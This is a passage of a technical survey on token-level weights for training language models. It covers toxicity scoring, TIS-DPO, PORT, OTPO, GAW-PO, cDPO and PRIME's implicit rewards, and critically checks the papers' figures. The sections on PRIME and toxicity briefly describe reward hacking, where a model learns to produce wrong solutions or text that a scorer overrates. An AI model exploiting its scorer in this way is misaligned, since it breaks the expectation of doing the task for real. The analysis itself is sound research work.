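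Success at steering can't replace this test, because scores that steer well can still be wrong for individual words. Zhang and Wan (2023), in *MIL-Decoding*, trained a network to score the toxicity of each token, using only labels for whole comments. When they steered GPT-2 with these scores, 7% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 14% for DExperts and 24% for GeDi. But the network also scored harmless words next to swear words as somewhat toxic, and it gave a high score to "ucker" in the name Tucker, probably because those letters often occur in insults.

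### From rewriting to training

When MaRCo masks a harmless word, the base model can put it back. If a training method instead removes that token from the loss, the model being trained doesn't learn from it, and no later step corrects the mistake.

MaRCo's distance has a more basic problem as a training weight. In the chess example, "beginner", "novice" and "idiot" all get the same distance, so they would get the same weight. If the three words occur equally often before the same later text, this shared weight cancels, and an ideal model would use "idiot" exactly as often as it appears in the training data. A weight of zero would also remove the harmless alternatives that loss masking depends on.

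False alarms are also a bigger problem in an ordinary corpus than in a collection of toxic sentences. Suppose one token in 1,000 is toxic, and a method finds 85% of the toxic tokens but flags 5% of the harmless ones. Only about one in 60 flagged tokens would be toxic. A random loss of 5% of the training text might be acceptable, but this loss would probably fall more heavily on African-American English and the names of minorities, given the bias that Xu and colleagues found.

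Training on the refilled text would avoid these gaps, but unlike loss masking, it could teach the model false claims that nobody made. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, MaRCo rewrote a sentence that blamed diversity for ruining a country so that it blamed "Trump and Russia" instead.

The two-sided log-ratio would be a better training score than the distance, and MaRCo's models already compute the probabilities it needs. It would still miss insults split into several tokens unless the method hid those tokens together. It also takes much more computation than DExperts, whose two models can score a 1,000-token document in one pass each, while hiding each token in turn takes 1,000 passes per model. Malmi and colleagues reduced a similar amount of computation by training a faster model to imitate their method's edits. On restaurant and shop reviews, the faster model changed the sentiment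 49.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the method it imitated.

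## Likelihood ratios as token weights in preference training

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. Scoring tokens is easier here than in pretraining, because the training already makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the scores only have to divide that effect among the tokens. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, used the log-ratio of a contrastive pair of models for this. Their experiment is much closer to training with DExperts scores than the one by Korbak and colleagues, whose weights came from a classifier.

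### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model while keeping a frozen copy of it as a reference. For each pair of responses, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [R(preferred) − R(rejected)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and R(response) is the sum over the response's tokens of

log P(token | preceding text, model) − log P(token | preceding text, reference).

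Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both sums are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training then makes every token of the preferred response more likely and every token of the rejected one less likely, with the same weight on each token. This weight shrinks as β times the gap between the two sums grows. At the usual β of 0.1, it falls to about a quarter of its initial value once the gap reaches 20. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

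If the rejected response is "You are a complete idiot today", DPO penalizes "You" and "today" as much as "idiot". TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling for DPO) instead multiplies each token's term in R by its own weight.

### Why a log-ratio can stand for a token's reward

The derivation of DPO starts from a reward r, a number that measures how good a response is. Suppose we want a model that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference. The best such model satisfies

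P(response | best model) ∝ P(response | reference) × exp(r / β)

This has the same form as the DExperts formula, with r / β in place of α times the log-ratio. Taking logarithms gives r = β × log [P(response | best model) / P(response | reference)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. A model trained with DPO therefore implies a reward for every response, which is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token.

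Liu, Bai and colleagues credit "From r to Q*" (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) with the idea of treating individual log-ratios as token rewards. In the token-level derivation, β times a token's log-ratio is the total reward expected after choosing that token, minus a baseline that depends only on the preceding text. So the score measures how a token changes the response's expected reward. For example, "today" scores near zero after "idiot" because the expected reward is already low.

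This reading assumes that people's preferences depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards, and that each response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. It also assumes that training has found nearly the best model for every context. The last assumption is the least realistic, since most contexts occur only once in the data.

### From score to weight

TIS-DPO computes each token's weight as

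w = k × exp(μ × clamp(log [P(token | positive model) / P(token | negative model)], L, U))

The positive model favours good responses and the negative model favours bad ones, so the log-ratio has the same sign as in DExperts. The clamp replaces values below L with L and values above U with U, which prevents exploding weights. Liu, Bai and colleagues set k to 1, L to −0.5, U to 1.5, and μ to 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones.

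In a preferred response, a token that looks good can count up to 4.48 times as much as it would under DPO, and one that looks bad as little as 0.61 times as much. In a rejected response, a token that looks bad can count up to 1.65 times as much, and one that looks good as little as 0.22 times as much. So the model learns mostly from tokens that look good in preferred responses and tokens that look bad in rejected ones.

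The table shows the weights for the invented sentence from earlier, treated as a rejected response.

| Token | Log-ratio | After clamping | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.35 |
| are | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.11 |
| a | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.22 |
| complete | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.65 |
| idiot | −3.0 | −0.5 | 1.65 |
| today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

With these limits, "idiot" gets no more weight than "complete", and less than twice as much as "today". The weights can protect the good parts of a rejected response, but they barely distinguish its worst word from a mildly suspicious one. This would be a serious drawback for toxicity, where a few words often provide most of the evidence.

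### Three ways to build the pair

The method that takes the least compute gives one model two opposite instructions, so it needs no additional training. The positive instruction describes the model as a harmless assistant that should refuse risky requests, and the negative instruction describes it as a harmful assistant.

The next method fine-tunes one copy of the model on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones, which is the DExperts construction with different labels. By Bayes' rule, a response's log-ratios then sum to the log-odds that it came from the preferred set. These log-odds should rise with the reward, but they are a different quantity.

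The third method runs DPO twice from the same starting model, once on the original data and once with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. In theory, the reversed run finds the best model for the reward −r. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a whole response would then be 2r / β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Liu, Bai and colleagues tested all three with LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH. They gave the trained models harmful requests, and the table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe. PPO and KTO are other methods of preference training.

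| Method | LLaMA2, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2, Anthropic-HH | Mistral, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| Best other baseline | 79.8% (KTO) | 71.2% (PPO) | 85.5% (KTO) | 65.8% (KTO) |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned pair | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-built pair | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

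GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with those of DPO. It preferred the version with the DPO-built pair 79% to 85% of the time and the version with the fine-tuned pair 67% to 71% of the time. The version with opposite prompts was close to even with DPO. The improvement was mainly in safety. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the DPO-built pair raised LLaMA2's helpfulness score from a reward model only from 7.9 to 8.0.

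Some of the published figures are doubtful. The paper's text reports safety improvements of 26.1% and 20.0% over the best earlier method, but its table gives 16.9 and 21.4 percentage points for LLaMA2, and 13.2 and 26.8 for Mistral. LLaMA2's row for opposite prompts also matches the row for TDPO, an unweighted token-level version of DPO, in everything except the win rates, apparently because of a copying error. Such errors could not easily explain the gaps between the three pairs, which are large and consistent, but the exact values may be unreliable.

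For summarisation, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. GPT-4 judged the results against the dataset's preferred summaries. Both trained pairs beat the baselines at every sampling temperature, and the DPO-built pair again did better than the fine-tuned one. The researchers left out the prompt method because opposite instructions for summarising are hard to write.

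Opposite prompts worked better when the model had written the training responses itself. On such data, they led to 68.3% safe answers, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the DPO-built pair. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that a prompted model scores other writers' text less accurately because that text differs from the model's own output.

### Testing the weights

When Liu, Bai and colleagues set every weight in TIS-DPO to 1, LLaMA2's share of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 96.7% to 74.9%, almost exactly the DPO result. The improvement therefore comes from the weights, not from the other changes to the loss. Extra computation doesn't explain it either, since TIS-DPO needs about three times as much training as DPO, and three epochs of DPO reached only 79.8%.

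Random weights did much worse, at 21%. However, the researchers say they drew these weights between L and U, which are limits on the log-ratio rather than the weight. If they drew them uniformly between −0.5 and 1.5, a quarter of the weights were negative, so training made those tokens less likely in preferred responses and more likely in rejected ones. The 21% would then be mostly due to this reversal, and would be weak evidence about the harm from positive weights on the wrong tokens.

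Clamping helped, but the exact limits mattered little within a reasonable range. Limits of −2 and 4 gave 95.8%, and limits of −4 and 8 gave 91.8%. The widest limits let a single token in a preferred response have a weight of almost 3,000, yet the result was still well above DPO's.

Liu, Bai and colleagues directly tested which words get high weights by asking GPT-4 to list the words that made a response harmless, then ranking all the tokens in the response by weight. The listed words had an average percentile of 88 with the DPO-built pair, 78 with the fine-tuned pair and 69 with opposite prompts, where random scores would give about 50. GPT-4 is an imperfect standard, since the example in its instructions lists "use", "any" and "addressed" as harmless words alongside "unethical".

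The weights also rose towards the end of long responses, both preferred and rejected. Since a rejected token's weight rises as its log-ratio falls, the log-ratios must drift up through preferred responses and down through rejected ones. This suggests that they partly reflect the whole response so far, as a running class probability does. If so, harmless words near the end of a rejected response would be penalized too much. Liu, Bai and colleagues attribute this positional bias to the DPO-trained models, which learn from preferences between whole responses, and propose shrinking the weights with position.

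### What the best pair implies for class-conditional models

The fine-tuned pair, the one that resembles ordinary class-conditional models, achieved 62% to 71% of the DPO-built pair's safety improvement over DPO across the two models and two datasets. This is encouraging for reusing DExperts-style scores, at least where the training text already comes in labeled pairs.

The DPO-built pair probably did better because its training rewards the contrast directly, as GeDi's discriminative loss does. Neither loss directly determines which token gets the evidence. But the agreement with GPT-4 suggests that the DPO-built scores were better distributed across tokens than the fine-tuned ones, even though they drift with position.

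A difference in scale is probably not the main reason. The DPO-built pair may produce larger log-ratios, but halving or doubling μ changed its share of safe answers by less than one percentage point.

The reversed DPO model also doesn't resemble a model of ordinary rejected responses, and seems to have learned an exaggerated version of what makes a response bad. In a test with Llama3-8B, it scored 2.5 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.6 for DPO. The reversed model's log-ratios are therefore unlikely to be calibrated evidence in the sense of Bayes' rule, yet they made the best weights. So a good training weight may not need to be an accurate probability ratio, provided it ranks the tokens well.

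The recipe doesn't transfer directly to toxicity data, because DPO needs two responses to the same prompt and the Jigsaw comments aren't paired. One could pair toxic sentences with rewrites from a method such as MaRCo, but the models would then also learn to recognise the rewriting method.

In principle, the same pair could steer the original model without a third training run. The positive model in the DPO-built pair is itself a DPO model, so on its own it is probably only about as safe as the DPO baseline. Like the expert in DExperts, though, it might achieve much more when combined with the negative model. The reported baselines don't include steering, so it is unclear how much the third training run contributes.

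### The theory behind the weights

Liu, Bai and colleagues justify their weights with a theorem about label noise. They call a pair noisy if the average token reward of the preferred response is no higher than that of the rejected one. If both responses have n tokens, and token rewards vary within a range of width c, the bound simplifies to

P(noisy pair) ≤ exp(−n × gap² / c²)

where "gap" is the expected difference between the two averages. With 50 tokens, a range of 4 and a gap of 0.5, the bound is 0.46. Doubling the gap or halving the range lowers it to 0.04. The bound therefore loosens as token rewards spread out and tightens as the two averages separate. One sentence in the main text wrongly links a greater difference in averages to more noise, but the appendix interprets the formula correctly.

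The theorem gives only weak support for the method. A looser upper bound doesn't mean there is more noise. The proof also uses an inequality that requires the token rewards to be independent, which is unrealistic for words in a sentence.

The step from the bound to the weights is more doubtful. The researchers define an ideal dataset in which the expected reward of the next token is the same in every context. They obtain it by dividing the probability of each token in the real data by w. Since w rises with the reward in preferred responses and falls with it in rejected ones, dividing by w makes high-reward tokens rarer in preferred responses and more common in rejected ones. The ideal data would therefore have a smaller gap between preferred and rejected responses than the real data, although the bound favours a larger one.

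The derivation also treats the weight as the same for every candidate token at a position, even though the weight's formula depends on the token. The experiments are therefore a better reason to use these weights than the theory.

### Wrong preference labels

Weights that reduce the influence of misleading tokens should help when some labels are wrong. Liu, Bai and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 20% of the training examples. LLaMA2's share of safe answers fell by 9.2 percentage points with DPO, compared with 4.9 using weights from the fine-tuned model pair and 3.5 using weights from the DPO-built pair.

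Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, designed a weighting method for this problem that needs no second model. They rank the probabilities of all tokens in a training batch, including both responses of every pair. At each position, they subtract the percentile of the preferred response's token from that of the rejected response's token. A large positive difference means that the model finds the rejected token much more predictable, which they take as a sign that the label may be wrong. The weight is

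w = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × difference in percentile)

with percentiles expressed from 0 to 1. It applies to both tokens at that position, even though the tenth words of two different answers may have nothing to do with each other.

According to their analysis, tokens should count for less if their label is likely to be wrong and their gradient is large. The percentile difference is an easily computed substitute for the product of the probability of a wrong label and the gradient's size, but its correlation with that product was only 0.45, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

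With 30% of the labels flipped, LLaMA2-7B trained with PORT on Anthropic-HH gave safe answers 55% of the time, compared with 42% for DPO and 53% for the best baseline. With 40% flipped, the rates were 53% for PORT, 38% for DPO and 48% for the best baseline. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, so PORT's lead over the best baseline at 30% is a difference of two answers. An answer counted as safe may be useless. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to push their sister into a river, and the model replies with a rambling account of Mother's Day, which the classifier counts as harmless.

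The weights can range only from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token counts more than under DPO, much as if β were higher. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the average gap in log-probability between good and bad responses from 0.09 to 0.31. Raising the exponent's factor from 0.1 to 0.3 increased it only from 0.29 to 0.31. Zhu and colleagues didn't report a setting in which every token had a weight of 1.5, so the benefit of varying the weights between tokens is unclear.

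They also didn't run TIS-DPO as a baseline. Its contrastive pair comes from the same preference data or from prompts alone, although they say it relies on an external reward model. They correctly say it takes more computation. Both papers tested 20% wrong labels, but with different training data and safety tests, so their figures don't show which method is more robust.

### Tokens that both responses share

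Researchers disagree about how to weight content that appears in both responses. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, give it more weight. They argue that the parts where two answers agree are more likely to address the question, while the rest is often incidental.

OTPO represents each token by the model's final hidden state and measures the distance between every token in one response and every token in the other. It then matches the two sets to minimize the total distance, while keeping the weights fairly close to equal. Tokens with close matches get more weight. OTPO then scales the weights in each response to add up to the length of the shorter response, so a longer response doesn't have more total weight.

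On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, OTPO's length-adjusted win rate was 2.6% to 10.9% higher than DPO's, but only 1.0% to 3.8% higher than the other baselines'. Several of those baselines also correct for length, so much of the improvement over DPO may come from the equal totals. Li, Huzhang and colleagues don't list TIS-DPO among their baselines.

OTPO seems poorly suited to reducing toxicity. If the preferred response is "You are a complete beginner" and the rejected one is "You are a complete idiot", the first four words have the same probabilities in both, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel if their weights match. Only "beginner" and "idiot" matter, and OTPO would tend to give them less weight because they match each other less closely than the shared words do.

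Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *GAW-PO*. A rejected answer may contain correct arithmetic before a wrong conclusion, and penalising the arithmetic could make the preferred answer harder to produce. They therefore ask whether penalising each token in the rejected answer would interfere with learning the preferred one.

One method compares the change in the model's parameters that would make a rejected token more likely with the change that would make the preferred response more likely. If the two changes point in similar directions, making the token less likely would probably also make the preferred response less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. The method also compares the token's direction with the average direction for all preferred responses in the dataset, and uses the higher of the two similarities. To limit computation, it measures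 these directions in a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

The formula, with s as the similarity score, is

w = σ(−s / largest absolute s in the response)

Preferred tokens keep a weight of 1. Because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, the weights of rejected tokens lie between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO thus weakens the penalty on every rejected token, but less so for tokens that conflict with the preferred response.

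The same word can get different weights in different places. In a chemistry example, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. The first token of an invented term tends to get a high weight, and the tokens that complete it tend to get low weights. Log-ratio scores follow a similar pattern for an insult split into two tokens.

### An independent comparison with TIS-DPO

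Dutulescu and colleagues included TIS-DPO with the DPO-built pair among their baselines. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 |
| DPO | 41.02 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 |

TIS-DPO was the best of the seven baseline training methods, but it beat DPO by only 0.32 points. The variation between runs suggests a standard error of roughly 0.2 points for this difference, so it could be due to chance. None of the 11 benchmarks measures safety, so the result doesn't contradict the large safety improvements that Liu, Bai and colleagues reported, but it does suggest that log-ratio weights have much less effect on mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

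GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 points over DPO is also hard to attribute to its weights. Dutulescu and colleagues trained GAW-PO with five times the learning rate they used for DPO and TIS-DPO. When they trained DPO at the higher rate, it performed similarly to GAW-PO at the usual β of 0.1.

The difference was clear only at β = 0.01 and below. At β = 0.002, the DPO model lost almost all its ability, while GAW-PO reached its best average in the comparison, 47.82. At this β, the gap between the two responses has to reach about 1,000 before the weight on DPO's gradient falls to a quarter of its initial value, so DPO keeps penalising rejected tokens long after it has separated the responses. Dutulescu and colleagues didn't test TIS-DPO at this setting.

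The GAW-PO experiments also tested whether a weaker penalty alone would be enough. Giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, scored 45.73 at β = 0.002, and random weights between 0 and 1 scored 44.46. These are fairer controls than the random weights in the TIS-DPO experiment, because none of these weights reverses the direction of training. Most of the protection against collapse therefore comes from penalising rejected responses less, and choosing the right tokens adds 2.09 points. More than half of that gain comes from one coding test, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.35 and equal weights scored 62.40.

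## Likelihood ratios from models of correct and incorrect reasoning

Researchers can test whether a particular word makes a solution to a mathematics problem go wrong, whereas deciding whether a word makes a comment toxic is a matter of judgment. They keep or replace the word, let a model finish the solution many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used this test to check the scores of a contrastive pair, then used the scores as token weights in DPO.

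### Scoring the tokens of a wrong solution

Their method, cDPO, starts with a model that writes 64 solutions to each training problem. Lin and colleagues sort these by their final answers. They fine-tune a positive model, p, on one correct solution per problem, and a negative model, q, on half of the incorrect solutions, so that it covers many kinds of error. Each token of a wrong solution then gets a score s:

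log s = (1 + β) × log p(token | preceding text) − β × log q(token | preceding text) − log Z

They set β to 1, so s equals p² / q divided by Z, where Z is the sum of p² / q over the vocabulary. This is the anti-expert-only formula from DExperts, with the positive model as the base model and the negative model as the anti-expert. So s is the token's probability under steering, and it lies between 0 and 1.

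In the DPO loss, Lin and colleagues give each token of the rejected solution a weight of 1 − s and each token of the preferred solution a weight of 1. They weight the preferred tokens equally because most are already right, and uneven weights might penalise some of them.

The table applies the formula to an invented position that only three words fit. The choice between "paid" and "owed" comes from one of the paper's examples, where "owed" leads the model to a wrong answer.

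| Word | Positive model | Negative model | Ratio p / q | Score s | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| gave | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| owed | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

"Owed" gets almost the full penalty, as it should. But because the formula squares p, "gave" gets about twice the weight of "paid", even though the two words have the same ratio. If both models assigned a word a probability of 5%, its log-ratio would be zero, yet its weight would be at least 0.95. Unlike a weight based on the log-ratio alone, the cDPO weight therefore mixes evidence of an error with how unpredictable the word is.

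### Testing the location by intervention

Lin and colleagues first located the decisive tokens without comparing likelihoods. They took 100 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For each token in a solution, they sampled 64 continuations of the text up to and including that token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which all 64 continuations failed.

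When the model was forced to choose a different token at that position and continue, 31% of single attempts were correct, and for 90% of the solutions at least one of 64 attempts was correct. Changing a single token can therefore raise the chance of success from almost none to a fair one.

The zero success rate is partly a result of how the token is selected. If the true chance of success after a token were 3%, all 64 continuations would still fail about one time in seven, so the search may sometimes stop too early. The definition also selects the token where the chance of success reaches zero, which may not be where it falls the most. If one token lowered the chance of success from 80% to 5% and a later one lowered it from 5% to zero, only the later one would count as critical.

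Such tests usually give the model the partial solution as a new prompt instead of resuming from the internal state it had while generating it. Matteson found that, at positions where the leading candidates were nearly tied, this changed the estimate of a token's effect 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating an exact resumption did. The problem matters more for judging a single token than for an average over 100 solutions.

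A critical token need not be a mistake in itself. In the 2025 conference version, Lin and colleagues report that critical tokens differ substantially from those usually regarded as errors. This is plausible, because a model can correct a wrong sum later, and an ordinary verb can commit it to the wrong calculation.

### How well the likelihood comparison agrees

For the contrastive pair, Lin and colleagues took 100 wrong solutions from each of three models and picked the token with the lowest s in each solution. They sampled 64 continuations with that token kept and 64 with a different token in its place.

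| Model | Correct, token kept | Correct, token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-math-7B | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 27.1% | 39.3% |

Replacing the token helped with every model, so the scores identify tokens that affect the answer. But they agree only partly with the first test. When the lowest-scoring token was kept, 16% to 27% of continuations were correct. Almost none would have been if that token were always at or after the critical one, so many of the tokens chosen by score must come before the critical token or have little to do with the error. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the two methods choose the same token.

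The test also doesn't show that the negative model is necessary. Because s depends on the square of p, the lowest score often belongs to a token to which the positive model assigns low probability, and such a token in a wrong solution is suspicious even without the negative model. Choosing the token with the lowest p would have been a useful control.

### Training results on GSM8K and MATH

Lin and colleagues trained the same three models and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. TDPO is the unweighted token-level baseline from the TIS-DPO experiments, and RPO adds a cross-entropy loss on the preferred solution to the DPO loss. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

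| Method | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | GSM8K, DeepSeek-7B | MATH500, Llama-3-8B | MATH500, Llama-3-70B | MATH500, DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.4 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 42.2 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 61.2 | 82.1 | 67.1 | 17.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 |
| DPO after SFT | 59.7 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 17.0 | 41.2 | 33.4 |
| TDPO after SFT | 62.3 | 83.3 | 69.6 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 32.4 |
| DPO | 59.6 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 33.0 |
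| RPO | 67.5 | 89.7 | 68.9 | 18.4 | 43.8 | 34.8 |
| cDPO | 67.9 | 90.8 | 72.9 | 19.6 | 45.6 | 35.0 |

On GSM8K, cDPO averaged 77.2%, compared with 70.5% for DPO and 75.4% for RPO. RPO doesn't use token scores, so almost three quarters of cDPO's gain over DPO can be achieved without them. cDPO's lead over RPO was 4.0 points for DeepSeek on GSM8K, but only 0.2 points on MATH500, which is one problem out of 500. Lin and colleagues mark every cDPO result as significant at p < 0.005, but a difference of one problem can't be that significant unless they averaged many runs.

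DPO often lowers the probability of both correct and wrong solutions, but in these experiments cDPO raised it for correct solutions and lowered it for wrong ones. The token scores may be the reason, but every cDPO weight on a rejected token is below 1, which also makes the penalty weaker overall. In the GAW-PO experiments, a weaker penalty alone provided most of the protection. The 2024 paper includes no run with constant or shuffled weights, and its learning rate for cDPO was twice that for the baselines. The intervention test is therefore better evidence for the scores than the training results.

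### PRIME: token rewards during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Every token of a solution normally gets the same credit. PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, adds a separate reward for each token:

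token reward = β × log [P(token | preceding text, scorer) / P(token | preceding text, reference)]

The scorer and the reference are both language models, and β is 0.05. The scorer is trained so that the sum of a solution's token rewards, converted to a probability by the sigmoid σ as in DPO, predicts whether the final answer is correct. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this method of getting token scores from labels on whole solutions, and found that adding step labels gave no further improvement.

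This is essentially GeDi's discriminative loss without the generative one, so it doesn't determine which token should get the credit.

The model being trained, the scorer and the reference all start as copies of the same model, which means that every token reward is zero at first. Each round then has four steps:

1. The model writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them.
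2. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the model.
3. The scorer and the reference assign the token rewards, and the scorer trains on the new solutions and their outcomes.
4. The model trains on its solutions, with a separate weight for each token.

The weight has two parts. The first is the solution's outcome minus the average outcome of the other three solutions. If only one of the four is correct, this part is 1 for the correct solution and −0.33 for each of the others. The second part is the sum of the rewards from the current token to the end, after subtracting a baseline. A bad step therefore lowers the weights of the tokens before it but not those after it, as in advantage-weighted regression.

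Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and tested it on seven benchmarks of mathematics and coding. After 240 steps, the average score was 41.0 with PRIME and 36.9 with outcome rewards alone, up from 28.8 before reinforcement learning. PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward as outcome rewards alone. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME took about half the time overall. Adding the token rewards to three other reinforcement learning algorithms raised the average score by 1.7 to 3.6 points. The size of the scorer made little difference. When the model being trained had 7 billion parameters, scorers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

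### Fixed and updated scorers

A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the model being trained changes. Cui and colleagues trained a scorer on 500,000 additional solutions and then froze it. It was good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy fell steadily during reinforcement learning. When they kept updating the same scorer, its accuracy rose and the trained model did better. The best results came from a scorer that started as a copy of the model and learned only from the model's own solutions.

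The decline occurs because the model begins to write solutions unlike those the scorer was trained on, and because training rewards the model for whatever the scorer overrates. Cui and colleagues compare their token rewards to potential-based shaping, a kind of extra reward that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. That guarantee requires the rewards to add up to the same total for every solution to a problem. In PRIME, the total is the scorer's estimate of correctness, so a model can gain by writing incorrect solutions that the scorer rates highly.

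Updating the scorer can also fail. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, updated a related scorer while training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Without correction for unequal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the scorer's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the model ended up worse than with a frozen scorer. Giving the rarer outcome more weight was enough to stabilise the scorer. PRIME's filter, which removes the easiest and hardest problems, also balances the outcomes and may be why Cui and colleagues didn't see a collapse.

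### Later findings on reliability

Gao and colleagues argue that PRIME's token rewards are poorly determined, because many ways of dividing the credit among tokens give the same total. They instead train the score after every token, not only the last, to predict the final outcome. The score is the average log-ratio so far, much like GeDi's length-normalised score. FUDGE also predicts the outcome from unfinished text.

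They tested both kinds of scorer on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the wrong step in a solution. They also compared PRIME with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, that used outcome rewards alone. The first two columns of results are F1 scores, and the other three are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Finding errors, PRIME-type scorer | Finding errors, new scorer | Outcome rewards only | PRIME | Outcome rewards and new scorer |
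|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

PRIME helped the Qwen models slightly and the Llama models not at all, a much weaker result than Cui and colleagues reported. The PRIME-type scorer was much worse than the new one at finding errors, but nearly as good at choosing the best of several complete solutions. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 46.7 on that second task and the new scorer averaged 46.8. A scorer can therefore judge whole texts well while assigning the evidence to the wrong parts of them. Some of the gap in finding errors on ProcessBench may arise because its format differs from that of the training solutions.

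Even the new scorer provides little information about individual tokens. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens and completed each branch once. Across 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's score and a correct final answer was 0.02. Most tokens in a solution hardly affect the answer, so a low correlation was likely. Lin and colleagues looked only at the most suspicious token in each solution, where a score is more likely to be informative.

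Summing token scores causes further problems. *LaSeR* (2025) computed the running sum of log-ratios between a reasoning model and its base model for 32 solutions to one competition problem. The sum grew with length in every case, which favours wrong solutions because they tend to be longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a similar objection from work on PURE, another method with per-step rewards. Summing imperfect rewards also sums their errors, and a model can learn to produce steps that get higher rewards than they deserve.

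### What carries over to toxicity

Both methods compare solutions to the same problem, which removes many differences of subject and style. Researchers could do the same for toxicity by sampling many continuations of each prompt and sorting them with a classifier. Models trained on these continuations would be less likely to score the name of a minority group as toxic than models trained on separate collections of toxic and non-toxic comments.

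A toxicity classifier would give less trustworthy outcomes, however, than a program that checks a number against the known answer, because the classifier makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Updating the scorer would keep it in agreement with the classifier, not with human readers. Gao and colleagues regard their method as most suitable for tasks with objective answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adds that PRIME works only with outcomes that are either right or wrong. This seems too strict, because Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the outcome for coding problems. A probability of toxicity could be used in the same way.

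To work for toxicity, the intervention test would also have to replace whole phrases and prevent equivalent ones. If a model may not write "idiot", it can write "moron", and the comment is just as toxic. Replacing single words would also miss phrases like "waste of space", in which no one word is an insult.

Even then, the test would measure how a word affects the rest of the text. That is the right thing to measure in mathematics, where only the final answer counts and "owed" is harmful because it leads to a wrong one. In "You are a complete idiot", replacing "complete" might prevent the insult, but the harmful word is "idiot". A training method that relied on the test could penalise harmless words that often come before insults.

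Fixed scorers becoming less accurate is less of a concern for pretraining. PRIME's scorer loses accuracy because the model keeps producing new text in response to the rewards, but a pretraining corpus does not change in response to its scores. A frozen pair of toxic and non-toxic models would therefore make the same errors throughout training.

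## Likelihood differences for choosing pretraining tokens

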